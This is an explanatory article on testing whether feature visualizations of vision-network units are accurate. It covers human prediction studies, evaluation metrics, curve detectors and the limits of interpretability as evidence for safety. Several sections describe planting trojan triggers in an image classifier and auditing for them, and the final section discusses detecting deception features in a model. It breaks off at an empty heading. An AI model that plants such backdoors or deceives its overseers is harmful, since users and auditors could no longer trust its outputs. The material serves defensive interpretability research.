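
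Looking at the least activating images too doesn't avoid the theorem, since the theorem already assumes that the minimum is known. These images can still be useful in practice, because when a neuron responds to most images to some degree, its weak responses can reveal preferences that its strongest ones don't. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes finding both the most and the least activating images for neurons in the macaque visual cortex, by synthesizing images and by screening large collections.

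### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that a misleading function exists but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn. They leave open how often training on real photographs produces such functions, because answering that would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

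The theorem covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible, but its proof constructs the data to suit the counterexample. Someone studying GoogLeNet knows that it learned from ImageNet photographs, and this may rule out many strange functions. The theorem is also about the error on the worst possible input, which may be an image that nobody would show the network. A rule with a large worst-case error could still work well on most photographs.

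People who see feature visualizations can predict some activations better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their assumptions may suit the units in the experiment. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the same assumptions would fail on other functions with the same extremes. How much this matters depends on how common those functions are in trained networks, which nobody has established.

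Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from highly activating photographs, ran activation maximization and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to have higher interpretability scores from an earlier study with human participants (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). However, a measure of how far the whole path deviated from a straight line was not clearly related to the scores. They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right given that they tried two measures and many path lengths.

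Measuring the unit's response between its extremes is often an easy way to reduce the ambiguity. A single measurement at $x = 0.5$ distinguishes the two functions in the table. Sampling can also help. Zhou and colleagues sample inputs in proportion to how natural and how activating they are, so samples for $x^5$ would gather near 1, while those for the other function would spread over much of the range. They also point out a problem with showing every photograph above some activation threshold. For a rare feature, most of these photographs will be only just above the threshold, so moving it slightly could change the selection and the feature's apparent meaning.

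### Exploration and confirmation

In their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. If a picture of unit 143 appears to show fur, a researcher following this advice would treat it as a reason to measure the unit's response to photographs of fur, not as proof that the unit detects fur.

Pictures need to be much more accurate if their suggestions are accepted without testing than if they are only used to generate hypotheses. Suppose a researcher forms one hypothesis about each of 100 units from its picture, and 30 of the hypotheses later prove correct. The pictures could save a lot of time if nobody had better ideas to start with, but someone who accepted all 100 hypotheses without testing them would be wrong about 70 of them.

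*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that neuroscientists have likewise used highly activating images for decades as hypotheses about what neurons encode. Broader sets of images often contradicted these hypotheses, since most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common. For example, one neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A hypothesis based on the centipede alone would be reasonable, but further photographs would show that it was incomplete.

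Exploration has risks too, because pictures influence which hypotheses people think of. If every picture of a unit shows human faces, a researcher may never test the unit on lion faces. Geirhos and colleagues advise combining visualizations with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. They warn that even this combination can be unreliable, partly because someone could deliberately manipulate a network to make both misleading. They also recommend running the layer check on any new visualization method.

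To move from exploration to confirmation, a researcher should write down the hypothesis, and a result that would count against it, before collecting new evidence. For unit 143, the hypothesis might be that fur activates the unit even when no dog is visible. It would fail if close-up photographs of fur activated the unit no more than other textures do.

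## Test the interpretation on new inputs

Suppose the pictures of a unit show dogs and cats, and a researcher guesses that the unit detects pets. To test this, they can list inputs that should activate the unit, such as new photographs of dogs and cats, and inputs that shouldn't, such as photographs of wolves, lions and empty dog baskets. They can then measure the unit's response to both. If wolves activate it as strongly as dogs do, the guess is wrong, even though it fits the original pictures.

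Researchers can test a visualization method in a similar way. They show people the pictures, ask them to predict a unit's response to new photographs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the difference as explanation utility:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

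If people choose correctly between two photographs 67% of the time with the pictures and 60% without them, the utility is 7 percentage points. Comparing 67% with the 50% expected from guessing would make the pictures look more than twice as useful.

### What people can predict from the pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on units inside a network. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range on ImageNet and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

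In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when their references were synthetic pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method. They reached 92%, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster, with real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Without references they were close to 50%. They did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. This is mildly reassuring about published examples, but an experiment with ten participants could easily miss a modest difference.

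In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts and lay people did not differ significantly. Photographs were still better when participants saw only one reference (73% against about 65%).

The photographs had an advantage because the reference and test images were both extreme examples from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly have to account for how units behave on natural inputs, which is a good answer as long as the claim is about photographs.

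Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what causes a response from what accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by making two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covering a different area of each with a square patch. They placed one patch to keep the activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that the channel responds to a dog's eye, for example, would choose the copy in which the eye was visible.

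The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers, and two of the researchers also did the task themselves.

| Reference pictures | Crowdworkers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Crowdworkers did significantly better with any kind of reference than with none, but the improvement was small, and no kind was significantly better than another. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is correct 63% of the time and requires no knowledge of the channel. People who saw synthetic pictures also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs did, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

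The experiment provides no evidence that synthetic pictures are better at showing causes. But a square patch is a crude intervention, and the pictures might help more with finer changes, such as replacing a texture while keeping the shape.

### Less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine models and 767 units. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic pictures did for every model. Participants scored around 80% with photographs on every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

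The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by using test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthetic pictures as references. It also fell sharply with real photographs as references, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

In a set of 50,000 photographs, only 500 would activate the unit more than one at the 99th percentile. The pictures may therefore help people recognize a few hundred extreme cases but be of little use for the rest. The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair because the unit might respond to one thing at the extreme and another slightly below it. Activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to two kinds of object can overlap in strength.

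### Recent tests

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. Participants also see what activates the unit least, so they can sometimes find the answer by elimination. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

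In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 seemed easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. Measured from these new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the order reverses. The flaw matters less for the comparison between photographs and synthetic pictures. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, photographs also helped participants more than synthetic pictures when all the references were strongly activating, so participants could not answer by elimination.

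Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. In one, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. A saliency map of the photograph determines the score, and a click on a spot with the map's average value scores 50. If that average is at the map's 70th percentile, a click on a spot at the 85th is halfway from the average to the top and scores 75. In the other, participants describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers measure how well the descriptions fit the images and one another.

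One study tested SAE features from six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people. Participants' clicks scored 86 for a ViT-B trained on labelled images but only 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels. People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though these descriptions agreed with one another least. Viewers' confidence that they understand a picture is therefore weak evidence that they do. The study can't show how much synthetic pictures contribute, because every participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and their saliency maps.

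Tests of newer visualization methods have been less demanding. The 174-person test of MACO, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes, included a group that saw no pictures. Görgün and colleagues later gave 42 people a similar task for ResNet50, but included neither that group nor one that saw photographs. For nine neurons inside the network, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL's pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with the older Fourier method's.

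Each person judged three neurons per method, so people answered 120 of 126 questions correctly with VITAL and 112 with MACO. If we treat the answers as independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The questions were probably also easy, since the older method had reached only 67% in the 2021 experiment. Since VITAL copies the statistics of strongly activating image patches, only a comparison with those patches could show that its pictures add something.

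### Why strongly activating inputs are not enough

A common way to check a description of a unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a "pets" neuron to explain what this misses. Their example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. We can score a description of it in three ways:

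- **Recall** is the share of activating images that fit the description.
- **Precision** is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
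| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a feature responds to pets. Someone who looks only at activating images is measuring recall, and the description "animal" gets a perfect score because they never see the bear, monkey or flamingo that doesn't activate the feature. Precision has the opposite bias because it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" scores as high as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) penalizes both errors and gives "pet" the highest score.

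Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for metrics. Both start with a correct description and the list of images that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the images from the list, which makes the description too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. The extra-labels test doubles the list with random images, which makes it too broad, like "animal". A useful metric's score should fall in both tests. The researchers measured how often the score fell by more than 0.001, both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated ideal units. To pass, a metric's score had to fall more than 90% of the time in every case.

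Five of the 18 metrics passed. The table shows how often these five, and four that failed, fell for real units.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
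| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Most of the failures happen because many units rarely activate. If a unit activates on one image in 1,000, a description that fits no image is 99.9% accurate. A metric that passes both tests can still be unreliable in other ways. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

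A top-and-random sample combines the most activating inputs with random ones, which saves a lot of labelling. The tests used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. Suppose a description is too broad, and the images it wrongly includes make up 0.1% of the dataset. The 25 random images will contain one of them only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, the description will usually score the same as the correct one.

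Recent work on vision models still uses such samples. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe SAE features from five strongly activating images. A language model then used the description to predict activations on five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The scores did not correlate with standard SAE metrics, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity, nor did those metrics correlate with one another. The new score may reward descriptions that are too broad.

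The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 SAE features from the language model GPT-2 small, in which another model judged whether marked tokens fit a feature's description. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

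This rule's exact score is uncertain because the stored tests don't record the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. With the marks placed at random in non-activating passages, the rule scored 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models. But another rule, which used only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. A test on photographs would have a similar fault if someone cropped the activating ones tightly and left the others whole.

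Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the description. Swapping descriptions between features is another useful check. On passages cut at random points, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it used shuffled ones.

### Select, hypothesize and verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built a test on new inputs into the process of describing neurons:

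1. **Select:** keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. **Hypothesize:** crop the images to the active area, group similar crops, and use CLIP to choose two descriptions for each group from a fixed list.
3. **Verify:** generate new images from each description, and calculate the share that activate the neuron more than 99% of real images do.

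For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the second step suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The neuron responded strongly to 98% of the images generated from the first description and 26% of those generated from the second. Studying the original images for longer might never have shown which description fit better. Still, 26% is far above the 1% of real images that pass the same threshold. The images generated for beards may also have shown curly coats, or the neuron may respond a little to beards. Images generated from unrelated descriptions would be a better baseline than real ones.

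On ResNet-50, the average share was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method in the comparison. Part of the gap arises because the researchers discarded every description that scored below the initial average and then averaged the rest. If four descriptions score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their average is 0.6, but discarding the first two raises it to 0.85 without improving any description. When Ji and colleagues left out this verification step, their method scored 73%. Filtering is useful to someone who wants only reliable descriptions, but 73% is a better measure of how good the method's initial descriptions are.

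The verification step measures something close to precision, so it favours narrow descriptions. For the pets neuron, "dog" would score as well as "pet". A researcher also has to check how many of the real images that activate the neuron fit the description, to find out what it leaves out. The generated images must also resemble the network's usual inputs. For a network trained on satellite images, the average share was only 75%, and the generated images looked clearly different from real aerial views.

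### How to run the test

A test of one description could go like this:

1. **Hold out data.** Split the images before making any pictures. Use one part to form the description and leave the other unopened. Photographs of the same animal or scene should go into the same part.
2. **Write down the prediction.** Before opening the held-out part, record the description, the metric and the score below which the description fails.
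3. **Sample the whole activation range.** Include images that activate the unit moderately, weakly and not at all.
4. **Add near misses.** For "pets", these could be wolves, lions, toy dogs and empty dog baskets. Report them separately, because deliberately chosen images would distort estimates for the whole dataset.
5. **Use blind raters.** Hide the activations and ask about several things in each image, such as pets, grass and furniture, so that raters don't know which one is the hypothesis.
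6. **Compare with baselines.** Score descriptions of other units on the same images, along with any simple rule that could exploit how the test was built.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 50,000 held-out photographs, and raters label 100 from each of three activation bands.

| Activation band | Photographs | Share with a pet | Estimated number with a pet |
|---|---|---|---|
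| Top 1% | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Next 9% | 4,500 | 40% | 1,800 |
| Remaining 90% | 45,000 | 10% | 4,500 |

Only 450 of the dataset's roughly 6,750 photographs of pets are in the top band, so "pets" is a worse description than that band alone would suggest. If we count the top 1% as activating the unit, recall is 0.90, but precision and IoU are both only 0.07. If we count the top 10%, recall falls to 0.45, while precision rises to 0.33 and IoU to 0.24. Because these scores depend so much on the cut-off, a correlation, which doesn't need one, is worth reporting too.

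Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest band. If 10 of 100 photographs there contain pets, the true share could be roughly 4% to 16%, or about 1,900 to 7,100 photographs. Extra labels are therefore most useful in that band, even though its images look uninteresting.

The researcher might now suspect that the unit responds only to pets seen close up. Because the labelled photographs helped form this hypothesis, testing it requires new photographs.

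To test the pictures instead of a description, a researcher needs four groups of people, with each group seeing either the synthetic pictures, real photographs, pictures of a different unit, or no pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 67% correct, each group must give about 740 independent answers, or 18 answers each from 41 people. More people are needed if some are consistently better at the task than others.

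## Use known answers and independent evidence

Nobody knows the correct interpretation of a learned unit in advance, so tests on new inputs can only compare an interpretation with more measurements. If researchers plant a feature, they know the answer and can check whether a visualization method finds it. This kind of test, called a positive control, shows how often a method misses real structure, whereas null models show how often it reports structure that isn't there. The bacterial nucleoid served as a positive control for freeze-fracturing, which barely showed it.

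### Triggers planted in a classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden behaviour in which a particular trigger makes the network give a chosen wrong output. The researchers altered or relabelled a small share of the training images, then trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

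| Kind of trojan | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji in the image gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | An image redrawn in the style of a jaguar gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the photograph gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then made 100 pictures per trojan with each of nine methods and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people saw its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

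With the best single method, people picked the correct trigger from a list of options 49% of the time on average. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the trigger, they recognized it only about 42% of the time. They would probably have done worse without the list.

Pictures made with the Fourier parameterization were among the least useful, but pictures of the same output units were among the most useful when the researchers used a different encoding, in which a small network generates the image. The encoding (or the settings that went with it) therefore determined whether people could see a feature that was certainly there. Someone who had only the Fourier pictures might have wrongly concluded that the network had no such feature.

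Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit, even though the researchers chose the ten inner units that contributed most to the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through many units, each of which also responds to irrelevant things. No method revealed the style trojans. People did best when they saw all nine sets of pictures, though the difference was not significant. The researchers attribute this advantage to the methods' different priors.

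The researchers gave the saliency methods an easier task, using images that already contained a patch. Of the 16 methods, only occlusion consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

### Later benchmarks

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. One entry beat the earlier record of 49%. Entrants also had to identify four secret natural-feature triggers, using any method but without a list of options.

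| Secret trigger and planted label | Correct entries, out of five | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon, "lawn mower" | 5 | None |
| Chair, "coho salmon" | 4 | White dog |
| Carrot, "drum" | 3 | Barrel, basket |
| Potted plant, "punching bag" | 3 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Some of the wrong guesses may reflect associations that a network could easily learn without any trojan, such as barrels with drums and boxing gloves with punching bags. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, whose entry was close to ordinary feature visualization, found that maximizing the class output tended to hide the trojans behind stronger natural features. They changed the objective, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

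The two entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a normal one, which helped them discard ordinary associations. Such a comparison is seldom possible for a bias learned from normal training data, because other networks trained on the same data will probably share the bias.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether a network's pictures change when the network does. They compared 24 deliberately abnormal ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random seeds. They counted an abnormal network as detected if its pictures differed more from the normal networks' pictures than any normal network's did. The only feature visualization method they tested, Caricatures, exaggerates a layer's response to a photograph. It detected all six networks with planted trojans, but only one of the four trained with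 the class number printed on some images and none of the three trained without any images of one class.

The test made the missing classes hard to detect. It used 50 random photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there was only about a 5% chance that any of them showed a given missing class. But Caricatures also did badly in a separate test of whether its pictures looked more unusual for the affected inputs. For the missing classes, it scored between 32% and 67% depending on the layer and class, compared with 50% for chance.

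*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent benchmark of 130 models. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score if some attribute is missing. One model, for example, gives birds a lower score unless they are on a beach. An AI agent then tried to discover the attribute by generating and editing images and measuring the model's response. Its descriptions predicted the model's behaviour less well when the attribute had a weaker effect. Even the correct description predicted less in those cases, so the agent's descriptions were not necessarily less accurate.

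The agent had more trouble with models that relied on two attributes. It found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that accepted either. The researchers think it stopped looking once it had found one. People interpreting feature visualizations could easily make the same mistake with a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

Similar tests now exist outside vision. For example, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a contest in which teams looked for triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models.

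### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

Planted features are probably easier to find than most learned ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so real debugging may be harder. The amount of altered data also matters. They relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so they labelled around 850 photographs of forks as "cicada". A class normally has about 1,300 photographs, so forks made up roughly 40% of the "cicada" images. Few accidental biases are likely to be so common within a class.

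The researchers also chose triggers that most people would recognize. A learned unit may respond to something that has no name, such as a particular change in texture, and a multiple-choice question would not show whether a picture depicts it well. Brief retraining may store a feature differently than full training does. In the models that Li and colleagues assembled, no unit learned the attribute, so these models are good for testing whether someone can discover a model's behaviour but can't show whether a picture of a hidden unit is accurate.

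Natural-feature trojans, however, closely resemble some associations that networks ordinarily learn. Any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, and the trojaned network learned to associate them with cicadas in much the same way. So if a method misses most planted triggers, its failure to show a bias in an ordinary network is weak evidence that there is no bias. Success on planted triggers is harder to generalize from, because a method that finds forks may still miss a subtler feature.

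### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The evidence is unusually good for one group of learned units, ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying them, and claim in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron detects curves in a particular orientation and that together the ten cover all orientations.

Feature visualizations of these neurons always showed curves, even when the objective included a term that rewarded variety among the images. The researchers also looked at photographs across the activation range of neuron 379, which is active in only 11% of cases. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images with a clear curve in the right orientation mostly produced strong activations, and flatter or broken curves produced weaker ones. When images are weighted by activation, clear and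 imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they visualized which units in the previous layer had caused neuron 379 to respond, and the pictures showed subtle curves that the labeller had missed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of those earlier units are themselves curve and line detectors, so a picture optimized to excite them might show a curve even if the photograph had none. Asking several other people to trace the edges in the disputed photographs would be a better check.

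The researchers also drew artificial curves with different orientations and radii. Some of these drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. When they rotated photographs of curves, one neuron's response faded as the next neuron's grew. However, tiny changes to a drawn curve sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less reliable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

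The weights provide another kind of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that each curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The positive weights are arranged along a curve. Later units that seem to detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect.

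In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting a network's weights by hand. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and orientations, though they handled colour and texture less well. This shows that the algorithm the researchers described can detect curves, but the learned weights are better evidence that InceptionV1 uses it.

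These lines of evidence are not fully independent:

| Evidence | What it shares with the other evidence | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs at all activation levels | The researchers' judgement of what counts as a curve | Optimizer and regularizer |
| Pictures of the earlier units that caused a response | Optimizer and regularizer | Very little |
| Drawn curves and angles | A choice of shapes guided by the pictures and photographs | Optimizer, regularizer and dataset |
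| Rotated photographs | Photographs chosen because they activate the neurons | Optimizer and regularizer |
| Weights from earlier units | Names for those units, based partly on pictures | Any new input image |
| Use by later units | Names for those units, based partly on pictures | Any new input image |
| Hand-built neurons | The drawn curves used for the comparison | Training, optimizer and regularizer |

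The photographs, drawings and weights all support the same conclusion without relying on activation maximization to produce the curve. Together they make a very strong case that curves excite these neurons, but a weaker one that nothing else does. Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might respond to other things in rare cases.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is less convincing when it argues that feature visualization alone establishes a causal link between what the picture shows and the neuron's firing. Its reason is that everything in the picture was added to excite the neuron, but some details may come from the regularizer instead.

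### What sparse autoencoders added

The tests with drawn curves also revealed orientations to which none of the ten neurons responded strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same network and found features that matched the known neurons, along with new ones that filled several of these gaps. The SAE also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the mixed feature was a failure of the SAE.

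Gorton used the same visualization method and the same kind of drawn curves as the earlier researchers, so only the way of finding units was new. The drawn curves are the best evidence here, but they need a baseline, because a mixture of two neighbouring curve detectors might also seem to fill the gap between them. Suppose each neuron's response follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. If two neurons' preferred orientations are 40 degrees apart, their sum peaks halfway between them, but if they are 60 degrees apart, it dips there. An SAE feature that peaks in the middle of a wide gap is therefore better evidence of something new than one that fills a narrow gap. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic count.

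In a later paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a related kind of network on InceptionV1's responses to rotated and mirrored copies of each image. The features formed families, including one of curves, without anyone sorting them by hand. Gorton then compared each feature's response patterns across rotations. A line feature's pattern repeated after 180 degrees, while a curve feature's repeated only after 360. This is expected, since half a turn leaves a straight line unchanged but makes a curve bend the other way. The result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a picture, although people still had to name the families.

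*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers and notes that understanding InceptionV1 as a whole will take much more work.

### People behind fences

Training data can sometimes serve as independent evidence. Researchers visualized output units of Inception v3 and picked out pictures that suggested something odd about ImageNet. The picture for "fence" seemed to include people confined behind the fence. The researchers checked the 1,300 training photographs for that class and found a few such scenes. The picture for "sunglass" contained reflected landscapes, and many of the training photographs for that class were close-ups of sunglasses with the surroundings reflected in the lenses.

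The researchers had at first mistaken the reflections for deserts. So the pictures led them to a real bias in the photographs, but one detail they saw came from their own interpretation.

Finding a few matching photographs is weak confirmation, however, because a class contains so many. If a detail occurs by chance in one of every 500 photographs, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 1,300 photographs will contain it. A better test would be to count how often people appear behind fences in this class and in similar ones, such as gates or cages. The "sunglass" result is stronger because the reflections were common in the source images.

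Neither check shows how much the network relies on the bias. The researchers inferred that people behind fences make an image look more fence-like to the classifier. To test this, someone could edit the people out of the photographs and measure the change in the "fence" output. The researchers also ran a Google reverse image search on a photograph of a person behind a fence, and it returned Wikipedia's entry on chain-link fencing. They suspected a connection with ImageNet but couldn't verify it, and the fence in the photograph could explain the result on its own.

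### How to choose a second method

As with mesosomes, agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they share the step that causes most errors. Suppose each of two methods shows a false curve for 20% of units that have nothing to do with curves. If their errors are independent, both methods will be wrong about only 4% of these units. But if a shared step produces a false curve in both methods for 15% of these units and the remaining errors are independent, both will be wrong about 15% of them.

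A researcher can choose a second method as follows:

1. List every step between the network and the claim. Include the copy of the network, the choice of unit, the optimizer, the regularizer, the selection of pictures and the person who interprets them.
2. List the steps of each possible second method in the same way, and mark those that it shares with the first.
3. For each shared step, ask whether it could have produced the detail in question. If it could, don't count the second method as independent support for that detail.
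4. Try the second method on a planted or otherwise known feature, to make sure it can detect this kind of detail at all.

Two methods can agree with each other and still be wrong about a network if both use a copy that software has altered. Gorton found that a widely used visualization library had introduced small differences into one layer of InceptionV1 that significantly changed the model's behaviour.

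The curve detectors are a good test case. Their visualizations contain small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for these lines but don't clearly favour one. The lines also appear in visualizations of other networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But those visualizations come from the same kind of optimization, so they don't rule out an artifact. An experiment on a macaque's visual cortex found a similar shape, but it also used a process like feature visualization.

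The weights are more independent evidence, and they suggest that the lines are real. Some earlier units that feed the curve detectors seem to respond to an edge with small lines sticking out of it, although those units were also named partly from pictures. The most direct test, which needs no optimizer, is to draw the same curve with and without the small lines, keep the contrast equal, and compare the neuron's activations.

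## Decide how much a safety claim can rest on the image

Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten neurons to support the claim that these neurons detect curves. A safety claim usually goes much further. Suppose a company has a model that takes both images and text. One feature's visualization is full of masks and crossed fingers, so someone labels the feature "deception". The feature stays inactive during a week of testing, and the company concludes that the model is safe to release. That conclusion depends on a chain of five links:

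| Link | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The masks reflect what the feature learned | Pictures made with other priors and from scrambled networks |
| Label | The feature is active when the model deceives someone, and seldom otherwise | Activations on new cases of deception and on near misses |
| Use by the network | The model relies on the feature when it deceives | Switching the feature off or amplifying it, compared with random features |
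| Behaviour | What happens in testing also happens in ordinary use | Predictions recorded in advance and checked under realistic conditions |
| No other causes | The model can't deceive, or do other serious harm, without this feature | A search with a known miss rate, and tests of behaviour |

Small doubts add up along such a chain. If each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of holding. The last link is much harder to establish than the others. If its chance is only 30%, the chance for the whole chain falls to 20%. If any link fails, the model may still be safe, but the image would not be evidence of its safety.

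A label like "deception" is especially doubtful. A model that summarizes spy novels has to represent deception, so the feature may be active whenever a text is about lying, even if the model is being honest. To test the label, a researcher needs cases where the model deceives someone, cases where it only reads about deception, and cases where it is honestly mistaken. Cases of real deception by the model are the hardest to collect.

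Even a feature with the right label may not affect what the model does. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a similar problem with attention, a mechanism that gives some words more weight than others. A model read that John and Sandra had each travelled to the garden, and was asked where Sandra was. It gave the most weight to "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. When researchers moved this weight to "garden" in John's sentence, the answer hardly changed. Both sentences contain the right answer, so the example is a little unfair, but someone who saw only the attention weights would have been too sure which word mattered.

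### A feature that detects but doesn't control

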